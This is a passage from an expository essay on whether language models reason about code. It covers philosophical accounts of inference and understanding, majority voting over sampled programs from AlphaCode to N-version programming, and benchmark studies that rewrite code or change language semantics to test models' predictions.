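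Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also offer a substitute for Boghossian's explicit taking. In a rich inferential transition, the thinker follows a rule and is also disposed to think "this, therefore that". A bare transition lacks that disposition. They imagine a logician whose theory rejects modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Her mind still follows the rule, but she isn't disposed to endorse the steps. A model might likewise make only the bare transition, if it tracked the program's values perfectly but wasn't disposed to accept "x is 4 and y is 3, therefore y + x is 7".

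### Steps that work for any content

Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, asks why a step reliably leads from truths to truths, or at least to probable truths. He doesn't require sentence-like structure. A network that labels photographs applies the word "train" to certain patterns of pixels, and this works only because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains. Shea calls such a step content-specific. The step from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because the same procedure would work for sharks and swimming.

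Shea says his distinction applies at the level where patterns of activity represent something. This is his reply to the objection that every step in a neural network is general, since the network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the numbers stand for. A photograph labeller and a system that does logic look equally general at the level of arithmetic, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which sort of computation a model performs.

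A content-specific system might have learned that text like the five-line program ends in "4 and 7". A system that used a general procedure would look up a stored value in the same way whether its name was "x" or "kettle" and whether the value was 7 or 612. Real systems could easily mix the two, as most adults do, by tracking names with a general procedure and recalling that 7 − 3 is 4. There may then be no single answer to whether the system reasoned its way to "4 and 7", but we can still ask which steps were general.

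Shea thinks human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and that each has its advantages. Content-specific steps are quick once learned, but a system that used only these would need a separate response for every possible input sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Shea used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to illustrate how content-specific computation handles long inputs, though he also said networks can learn general procedures. Millière and Buckner count a network that learned to track variables through symbolic programs as a clear case of this, but they leave open whether its steps are bare inferential transitions.

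A test for reasoning can't reasonably require every step to be general, because people would fail it too. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Millière and Buckner report that language models show similar effects. So when a model does worse on a program with strange variable names, this is evidence that content affects its reasoning, but not that it lacks a general procedure.

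### A lower bound from animals

Cameron Buckner's account of inference, which he developed to cover animals without language, is the least demanding. In this debate, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whom Boghossian discusses, sees reasoning in the piping plover but only a reflex in the frog. A frog will repeatedly swallow lead shot rolled past it, as if the shot were a fly. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless.

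On Buckner's view, an animal can make a practical inference by judging how similar a new situation is to familiar ones. Its representations can be more like maps than sentences, and it can use rules of thumb that suit its environment instead of logic. Millière and Buckner say that a language model would meet this standard if its internal states changed according to procedures that generalise and are sensitive to structure, not just by activating memorised input-output pairs.

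A system could meet this lower bound by recognising the five-line program as a swap with its last line missing and adjusting the familiar answer, without going through the program line by line. A system would resemble the frog if it kept answering "3 and 7" to anything like a swap, however often someone corrected it.

Sensitivity to structure comes in degrees, and a large enough collection of partial rules is hard to distinguish from one general procedure. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in language. This seems right, at least for the less demanding kinds of inference. If so, it is more useful to find out how far a system's procedures extend than to decide whether to call them "inference".

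### Understanding why

A system might make every inference correctly and still not grasp why a program behaves as it does. Suppose a teacher tells a student why the final y always equals the starting x. The student then knows the reason but may only be able to repeat the explanation. In a 2016 paper on understanding why, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that such a student lacks a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out the right conclusion and explanation in similar cases.

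Altered questions are a good test of this. If y starts at 50 instead of 3, the program prints −43 and 7, and someone who understands it knows before doing any arithmetic that the second number is still 7. They can also say that starting x at 8 would make that number 8. If the third line added y instead of subtracting it, they could work out that the final y would be the starting x plus twice the starting y, which is 13 with the original values.

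A coding agent complicates the test, because it could run the program with various starting values until it found one that printed 8. That would be a sensible way to get the answer, but it wouldn't show that the agent understood why the answer was right. A better question would be whether the final y equals the starting x for all whole numbers, since trial and error can't cover every case. The agent would need an argument, or at least a pattern it had some reason to trust.

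### Naur's theory of the program

Real programs also have a purpose, which is central to Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur thought the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, not the program text, and he called this knowledge a theory. He took this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, someone who has a theory can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

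For Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to what the program deals with in the world, justify why each part is written as it is, and respond well to requests for changes. The five-line program has no purpose for such a theory to explain, but the shop owner's script does. A programmer who had the script's theory could say that a row stands for a customer and why name and postcode seemed enough to identify one. On hearing about the mother and daughter who share both, the programmer would see what to change.

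Naur's evidence came from experience with large programs. One group had written a good compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. A second group wanted to extend it and had its full text, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

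Naur concluded from this that documents can't convey the whole theory. Modifying a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He argued that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can do so for resemblances between faces, tunes or tastes of wine.

### Can a language model have such a theory?

Naur's paper has become a standard reference in arguments about AI-written code. In the essay *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, the programmer Dave (2025) argues that a language model can only appear to have a theory. In Dave's view, people build theories by doing the work, whereas models train on the resulting text, and no text contains the theory that produced it.

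Naur supports the point about text, but it applies best to a model that has only read programs. An agent that changes a program, watches it fail and tries to find out why does at least some of the work. The contrast between having a theory and appearing to have one also fits awkwardly with Ryle's view. He explained many mental abilities in terms of what people are able and disposed to do, and opposed the idea of a hidden inner performance behind them. If an agent could explain, justify and modify a program as well as its authors across a wide range of questions, Dave would need to say what was still missing.

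Naur might have said that a human being was missing. *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, quotes him as writing that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings", and criticises him for making it sound like the private property of individual programmers. His argument that rules can't capture the relevant resemblances counts against systems whose designers have to write down criteria for similarity, but it doesn't support restricting theories to humans. Neural networks learned to recognise faces without anyone writing down such criteria, so they may be able to learn the resemblances that matter in programs too.

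The software engineer Sean Goedecke takes the other side in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. He points out that agents make changes that work, and that their logs are full of hypotheses about the program, attempts to test them, and revisions. He admits that the working changes might come from matching a program to similar ones in the training data, or from local theories that cover only part of it. The logs are suggestive, but they are good evidence only if the written hypotheses guide what the agent does.

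Goedecke doesn't think agents' theories are always good. He says he rejects about 80% of what his agents produce after a quick look, because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and only about 10% ends up in the code he submits. He thinks the bigger problem is that agents can't retain their theories and have to build a new one each time they start. That would put an agent in a worse position than Naur's second group, who could remember the advice they had been given.

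The compiler story suggests a test that neither Dave nor Goedecke proposes. Someone could give an agent a well-designed program and a series of new requirements, then ask the original programmers whether the agent's changes used the existing structure. Naur says that programmers can often make a given change correctly in many ways, some of which extend the design naturally while others are patches stuck on the outside. Tests that check only a program's output can't distinguish these.

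### A graded scale

Understanding could also be a matter of degree. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Mirabel Reid and Santosh Vempala, AAAI 2025) defines five levels of understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Its main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3, the last remainder before zero.

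| Level | What a person or model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get the right answer on easy inputs | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the steps for a given input | Do the same for 462 and 948, with working |
| 3. Representation | Give instructions that work for any input | Write a function for any two whole numbers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 |
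| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out what happens if the algorithm or its input changes | Decide whether doubling the larger number always means more divisions |

The level 4 answer is 34. The level 5 answer is no, because 3 and 2 need two divisions, while 6 and 2 need only one. Reid and Vempala note that a fixed script could pass the first three levels, and they count only the last two as deep learning in the educational sense.

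Reid and Vempala gave questions at each level to students on algorithms courses and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some questions were about Euclid's algorithm and others were about the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of pipes by repeatedly choosing a route with spare capacity and filling it. They analysed 23 of the 34 students, after removing those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who left most of the questions blank. The models took the same surveys and versions with random numbers, and each answer received a mark from zero to two.

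The students' average marks fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the top two levels, as expected if the scale measures depth of understanding. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall but below them at level 5. The models didn't follow the human order of difficulty, though. They were nearly perfect at writing code (level 3) but worse at carrying out the algorithm by hand (level 2), which the students found easier than writing code. Code for famous algorithms is common in training data, so a model can be strong at level 3 without the level 2 skills a student would normally learn first.

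One task was to construct a network in which Ford–Fulkerson would fill exactly six routes. Six of the nine students who got this question drew six separate routes from start to finish, and the other three didn't attempt it. None of the models' networks needed six routes, and the networks had no discernible pattern. The students seem to have known what sort of network would work, probably without running the algorithm in their heads. That knowledge is close to what Hills means by understanding. GPT-3.5 also gave a "counterexample" to a true statement, in which it calculated 2 for both sides but wrote that they were unequal.

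These models are now several generations old, and the sample of students was small. Reid and Vempala decline to conclude that the later models understood the algorithms better than undergraduates did, partly because the students may have been tired. They argue that the models must have done more than recall answers, since the random numbers made the exact questions new. This argument is fair for the calculations but weaker for levels 4 and 5, because many textbooks discuss the hardest inputs for Euclid's algorithm. Using an algorithm invented for the test would be more informative.

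The scale is also designed to ignore how a system gets its answers, so Block's machine could reach the top level. Someone who cares about inference would want to look inside the system, whereas Naur would want to see it modify a real program. The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system because different evidence is relevant to each.

| Account | Evidence that matters most | Evidence that settles little |
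|---|---|---|
| Boghossian's Taking Condition | Whether the system treats its premises as reasons, controls its conclusions and can be responsible for them | Correct answers, or the word "so" in its output |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions | Sentence-like internal states, and a built-in logical rule that produces the step | How often the system answers correctly |
| Shea's non-content-specific computation | Whether the same internal procedure operates when names and values change | Accuracy on familiar programs |
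| Buckner's lower bound | Flexible responses to new cases, guided by the structure that matters | Whether the steps follow formal logic |
| Hills's understanding why | Explanations in fresh words and answers to altered questions | Correct execution, or a repeated explanation |
| Naur's theory of a program | Explanations, justifications and changes that fit the program's design and purpose | Passing tests of the program's output |
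| Reid and Vempala's scale | Marks on questions at each level | How the system reaches its answers |

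## What agreement among many sampled programs shows

Most of these accounts require some knowledge of how a system reached its answer, which developers often do without. They have a model write many programs, compare what the programs do, and keep one that behaves like most of the others. This method can be good at finding correct programs. It also fits the sceptic's phrase "statistical convergence" unusually well, because the choice depends on how many programs behave the same way.

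### How AlphaCode chose its programs

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is now mainly of historical interest, but its method is easy to follow because it had separate steps. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe them:

1. The model read a problem and wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To get more variety, the software attached random labels to the request, such as "brute force" or "number theory".
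2. A computer ran each program on the few example tests printed with the problem and discarded those that failed, which was about 99% of them.
3. A second model made up more inputs for the problem. Nobody knew the right outputs for these, but the software could run the remaining programs on them and group together the programs that gave the same outputs.
4. The system submitted one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, up to a limit of ten.

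Agreement matters only in the last two steps. Li and colleagues found that starting with the largest group worked best. They suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike.

In ten simulated contests, each with more than 5,000 human participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%. It solved 34.2% of one set of new problems with a million samples per problem, and 29.6% of another set with 100,000. Without grouping, the same model solved 31.8% and 27.7%, so agreement added only about two percentage points. The example tests contributed far more. The computer scientist Ernest Davis estimated in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) that the success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them.

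Davis also saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in the method, though with very well-trained monkeys. The training matters a lot because AlphaCode had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁷⁸⁰ ways to type 200 of them, and a million random attempts would have essentially no chance of producing a working program. The samples also depended closely on what the problem asked for. When Li and colleagues gave a smaller version of the model a description of the opposite problem, the share of its programs that solved the original fell from 17.1% to 0.1%. With a wordier description of the same problem, the share was 19.4%. Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, acknowledged that AlphaCode had a million candidates and help from example tests, but still thought the feat remarkable.

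The journal Science published the AlphaCode paper in December 2022 with a commentary by J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the passage that GeekWire quotes, Kolter was most surprised that AlphaCode had "no explicit built-in knowledge about the structure of computer code". It had learned that structure from examples. This is still broadly true of the networks that write code, but the fact that nobody put knowledge of programs into them by hand doesn't show that they lack it.

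The larger change since 2022 is that current agents respond to a failed test by reading the error and editing the program, whereas AlphaCode threw the program away. This also undermines Davis's tentative prediction that if a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program might take 10⁶⁰, because all ten 20-line parts would have to be correct in the same sample. A system that can test each part separately needs about ten million samples in total, and fewer if it learns from its failures.

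### When a majority helps

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6, and we draw 11 independent samples. A correct majority needs at least six right answers. The probability of exactly k right answers is

C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are the right ones. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives about 0.75, so a majority vote is right 75% of the time. With 101 samples the figure is about 98%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, however, voting makes things worse, and 11 samples give a correct majority only 25% of the time.

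All this assumes that the errors are independent. If the samples are always all right or all wrong, a majority vote is right 60% of the time, whether there are 11 samples or a million.

Samples drawn independently from the same model can still share errors. A model with an average accuracy of 60% needn't have a 60% chance of being right on every question. It might be almost certain to get six questions in ten right and the other four wrong. Voting can't help in that case, because more samples only give a better estimate of the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

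Programs can behave in many different ways, so a correct answer needs only a plurality (more samples than any rival), not a majority. Suppose 20% of the samples are correct and the other 80% are spread evenly over 16 wrong behaviours, with 5% each. Among 1,000 samples, the correct group is then the largest, with about 200 members against about 50 for each rival.

A single common misreading is enough to spoil this. If 30% of the samples misread the request in the same way, they form a group of 300, which outnumbers the correct group. This could easily happen with the shop owner's script for removing duplicate customers, because many samples might treat a shared name and postcode as proof that two rows are the same person. AlphaCode could recover from such a mistake because it would next submit a program from the second-largest group, which the contest would accept, but the shop owner runs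 only one script.

### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and picks an output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

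Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs.

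If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but not both. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so local teaching is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

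In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When run on a million inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

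The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

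Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total, and outvoting it explains much of the improvement. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, close to the number on which any two programs failed together. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the shared ones.

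### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions instead of programs. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

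Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's general preference for certain options. It still finds signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share errors and that each model is confident in those errors. This part of the study covered only 46 questions, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

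Correlated errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but they can't fully explain the result, because fifteen models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority if their errors were independent.

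These studies are about facts and law, where a model can't run anything to check its answer, so the percentages may not apply to code. But the circle mistake shows that different code-writing models can also share errors.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, at least one program is wrong. Some safety systems relied on this in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway software that turned the signals red whenever two separately written programs disagreed.

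Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measurement that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. For a given task, a model's incoherence I is the probability that two of its sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. Its error E is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output. They prove that

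I ≤ 2E

Two programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that they disagree, which is the incoherence, is at most 2E. An incoherence of 0.3 therefore means that the error is at least 0.15.

The inequality gives a minimum for the error but no maximum. In the earlier case with one correct behaviour at 20% and 16 wrong ones at 5% each, two samples behave alike with probability 0.2² + 16 × 0.05² = 0.08. If different behaviours always give different outputs, the incoherence is 0.92, so the error must be at least 0.46, but the true error is 0.8. If every sample makes the same mistake, the incoherence is 0 and the error is 1.

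Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two standard sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They drew ten programs per task from each model and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. When a model made some error on a task, its programs disagreed 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. For one model, GPT-4o, drawing 50 programs instead of ten raised this detection rate from roughly 70% to just over 80%. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness.

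On tasks where all ten programs agreed, the average error was 19% for MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 11%. So agreement was evidence of correctness, but the error on MBPP was still substantial. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be due to vague task descriptions or faulty reference answers.

They also report no false alarms, but this depends on each task having only one right output for each input. If someone asks for any two numbers that add up to ten, one program can return 3 and 7 and another 4 and 6, and both are right. If the shop owner's scripts disagree, the request might have been unclear, which would be worth knowing before running any of them.

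### Similar representations, different answers

Models can also agree internally, by representing the same inputs in similar ways. Some researchers think this similarity increases as models grow because they are all approaching the same accurate picture of the world. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether the similarity extends to reasoning. They gave 16 models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then measured how similarly each pair of models represented the problems, on a scale from 0 to 1.

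A network processes text in successive layers. Usama and Chang split each network at the first layer where a small classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would get the problem right. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Similarity was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), so it wasn't a sign of success. It was also higher for pairs of models that gave different answers than for pairs that gave the same one.

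Usama and Chang conclude that models take in problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. Their results are good evidence against treating similar representations as a sign of shared understanding, especially since untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The evidence for different reasoning is weaker. Late layers prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies might do this differently even after much the same earlier steps. The measurements also come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything, so they leave out any steps the model writes in a reasoning trace.

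The mathematics problems were an exception to the pattern, because models were more alike on easy ones (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. None of the 800 problems involved programming. Tracking the values of variables in a short program seems closer to arithmetic than to common sense, so successful models might resemble each other there too, but this is an untested guess.

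### Evidence without an explanation

Suppose 95 samples out of 100 predict that the five-line program prints 4 and 7. This agreement is a good reason to believe the prediction if nothing besides its being correct is likely to have produced the agreement. But it doesn't explain why the program prints those numbers. Someone who knew only the count couldn't say what the program would print if the third line added y instead of subtracting it, and would have to draw another hundred samples to find out. By Hills's standard, this person would know that the program prints 4 and 7 without understanding why.

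Choosing a program by counting matching samples involves no reasoning about the program, but the model may still have reasoned when it wrote the samples. A hundred careful students would also agree on 4 and 7, because each would have worked them out.

A defender of the method can reasonably reply that people also rely on agreement, as when patients get second opinions or scientists trust a result more after another laboratory repeats it. People who work separately can share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did. So agreement can count as evidence, provided we ask what else could have caused it. Much else could make samples from a single model agree, because they all come from the same weights. Drawing a hundred of them is like asking one doctor the same question a hundred times, with the doctor forgetting each consultation. Using several models helps somewhat, but they have learned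 from much of the same text.

People can also overrule a majority. One mathematician who finds a gap in a proof can change the minds of a hundred who had accepted it, because the others can check the gap for themselves. A vote among programs only counts answers, so a program that finds the right circle will lose to two that find the wrong one. But anyone who draws the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) can see that a circle of radius 5 covers them, however many programs answered 13.

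## Experiments that test whether models follow what code does

An experimenter can find out what a model's answer depends on by changing the program and asking again. Counting how many samples agree doesn't show this. If the model gets its answer from what the code does, the answer should stay the same when an edit leaves the code's behaviour unchanged, and should change to match when the behaviour changes.

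Here are some changes to the five-line program, with the correct outputs and those of a system that always completes the familiar swap.

| Change | Correct output | Output of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| Rename x and y as "kettle" and "t8Qz" | 4 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| Write the fourth line as y = x + y | 4 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| Start y at 5 instead of 3 | 2 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
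| Put the fourth line before the third | −3 and 10 | 3 and 7 |
| Make "+" mean subtract and "-" mean add | 10 and −7 | 3 and 7 |

A system that always completed the swap would give the same answer when someone renamed the variables, so stability under renaming is only good evidence if the system also responds to changes that affect the result. The last row is the hardest to get right from habit, because a system that repeats "4 and 7", the correct answer under the ordinary rules, hasn't followed the new ones.

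### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested six models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The models had to predict what Python programs return for a given input. The test used 479 programs from programming contests and 800 short functions that a language model had written.

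Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then rewrote the programs in five ways without changing what they did. They renamed variables, flipped comparisons, swapped the two branches of an "if" and negated its condition, replaced one kind of loop with another, and moved the last pass or two of a loop outside it. The models' predictions varied by up to 37% across these rewrites.

One of their examples is a function that collects n different positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to a given target, and returns their sum. It starts with a set containing only 1, and a loop adds numbers while the set has fewer than n members. If n is 1, the loop never runs and the answer is 1. The model Qwen2.5-Coder predicted that the loop would run once and answered 3, then corrected itself when told it was wrong. Another model, SemCoder, was right the first time. But when the experimenters changed the set's name from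 "arr", a common abbreviation of "array", to "eAJMfVcq", neither model found the answer.

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on more thorough rewrites. They had seven language models solve the same programming problems and kept solutions that passed the tests, had some complexity and didn't share too much wording with each other. This left 255 programs for 60 problems, or about four versions of each. Eight models then predicted the programs' outputs.

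When answering directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on about 95% of versions on average, but got every version right for only 85% of problems. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 88% and 56%. We would expect occasional slips to produce much of this difference, which Gao and colleagues call a robustness gap. If a model is right on 95% of versions and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get four out of four versions right about 81% of the time. For a model that is right on 88% of versions, the figure is 60%. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence that changes in wording cause these models' errors.

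A comparison between families of models gives better evidence. Each family did best on code its own members had written. Anthropic's Claude models were right on 94% of programs by Claude models and on 86% to 91% of programs from other families. What a program does doesn't depend on who wrote it, so style seems to affect the predictions. The effect was small for OpenAI's models, which scored 98% on their own family's code and about 97% on other families' code. People probably also find code easier to read when it resembles their own.

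These figures can also become outdated quickly. On the strict measure, which requires every version to be right, Claude 3.7 scored 12% when it answered directly, while the later Claude 4.5 scored 66%.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A system can give the right output for a bad reason. If a test on the five-line program checked only the final value of y, a system that completed the swap would answer 7 and get full marks.

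Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the models' explanations of their correct predictions to look for flawed reasoning. For Llama 3.2, 61% of the correct predictions rested on flawed reasoning. The model was right on 41% of the programs, sometimes only after being told that an earlier answer was wrong, so it gave a right answer with a sound explanation for just 16% of them. But Llama 3.2 was the smallest of the six models and the only one without special training on code. Qwen2.5-Coder was right on 62% of the programs, and only 13% of its correct predictions rested on flawed reasoning. The difference between the two models seems more important than the 61% figure, which describes the worst case.

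Gao and colleagues wrote 243 questions, with the help of language models, about intermediate states, such as the value of a variable on the second pass through a loop. Although GPT-5 had predicted the final outputs well, it got only 19% of these questions right when it wasn't asked to reason step by step. Gao and colleagues call this superficial execution. When GPT-5 was told to reason step by step, its score rose to 65%.

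GPT-5's low score on the intermediate questions is doubtful evidence that it usually guessed the output without following the program. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 62% and 68% of these questions correctly without step-by-step instructions, though both were clearly worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs. It would be strange if GPT-5 were better at predicting how programs end but so much worse at working out what happens along the way. Part of its low score may come from how it responded to a request for just the answer.

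With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on the intermediate questions, although their strict scores for outputs ranged from 34% to 88%. Models with such different abilities would be unlikely to score so similarly by chance. Perhaps about a third of the questions are ambiguous. One of Gao and colleagues' example questions is about "step 22" of a run, and the answer could depend on how one counts steps. Human experts checked the questions, so this is only a suspicion.

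Even a model that genuinely fails on intermediate states could have reached the right final answer by a valid shortcut. Someone who notices that the final y always equals the starting x can answer 7 without working out x after the third line. But that person could work it out if asked, and a system that couldn't would understand the program less well than its answer suggested.

### Families of nearly identical problems

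The same method works for writing programs. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built a test called Turbulence from 60 question templates, described in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, which extends a 2025 conference paper. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from one position to another, inclusive. Filling in different positions, such as 1 and 8 or 100 and 200, produces a family of nearly identical questions.

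Honarvar and colleagues made 100 questions from each template and put each question five times to 22 models, at two settings of output randomness. This produced 1.32 million answers. They automatically ran each program on a fixed set of tests, then compared its outputs with those of a correct solution on random inputs. They argue that a system that can truly reason would be unlikely to solve the example for many pairs of positions yet fail for positions 100 and 200.

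The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had median scores above 95% across the 60 families, but each did unusually badly on 9 to 14 of them. A model that solved most of a family but kept failing on particular numbers would be better evidence of patchy knowledge than these low scores, because a model can score badly on a family by failing every question in it, which only shows that the task is too hard for that model.

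Honarvar and colleagues distinguish models that fail erratically from models that consistently fail the same questions. They measure the share of questions in a family that a model solves at least once in five attempts, and the share that it solves all five times. If these are 100% and 40%, the model can solve every question but is erratic. If both are 80%, the model fails the same fifth of the questions on every attempt, and an experimenter can look at what those questions have in common.

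Changing the numbers in a question can also change its difficulty. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately included cases such as a request for all elements between positions 0 and 1, excluding both ends, where the right answer is always an empty list. People also make mistakes on such cases. The questions can also be faulty. Two experienced programmers tried one question from each template, and their answers led Honarvar and colleagues to reword ten templates and correct ten of the automatic checks. Without these changes, some models would have lost marks for correct programs.

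None of the 22 models was a reasoning model that writes a long trace before answering. OpenAI's o1 was available at the time, but Honarvar and colleagues lacked access to it and would have found it too expensive. Their results therefore describe an earlier generation of models.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Rewriting code or using new numbers doesn't change the rules of the programming language. Thimmaiah and colleagues changed those rules and included the new ones in the prompt. They reported large drops in accuracy, but results differed enormously between models.

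They altered a small version of the language C in two ways. First, they swapped the meanings of opposite symbols, so that "+" meant subtract and "<" meant greater than. Second, they replaced the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever appears in training data, so a model had no old meanings to overcome. The table gives the percentage of short programs, typically about 19 lines long, for which each model predicted the final state correctly.

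| Model | Ordinary rules | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with step-by-step instructions | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

QwQ 32B did well when the rules used symbols it had rarely or never seen, so it could read and apply them. It failed when the symbols already meant something else. Together, these results are good evidence that the symbols' usual meanings were overriding the instructions. Thimmaiah and colleagues also found that most of the models could match the formal rules with English descriptions almost perfectly, so misreading the notation is unlikely to explain the failures.

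But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point. The paper's title, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, fits most of the models tested, but Gemini could follow rules that conflicted with its training, at least on short programs. This one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that language models in general can't.

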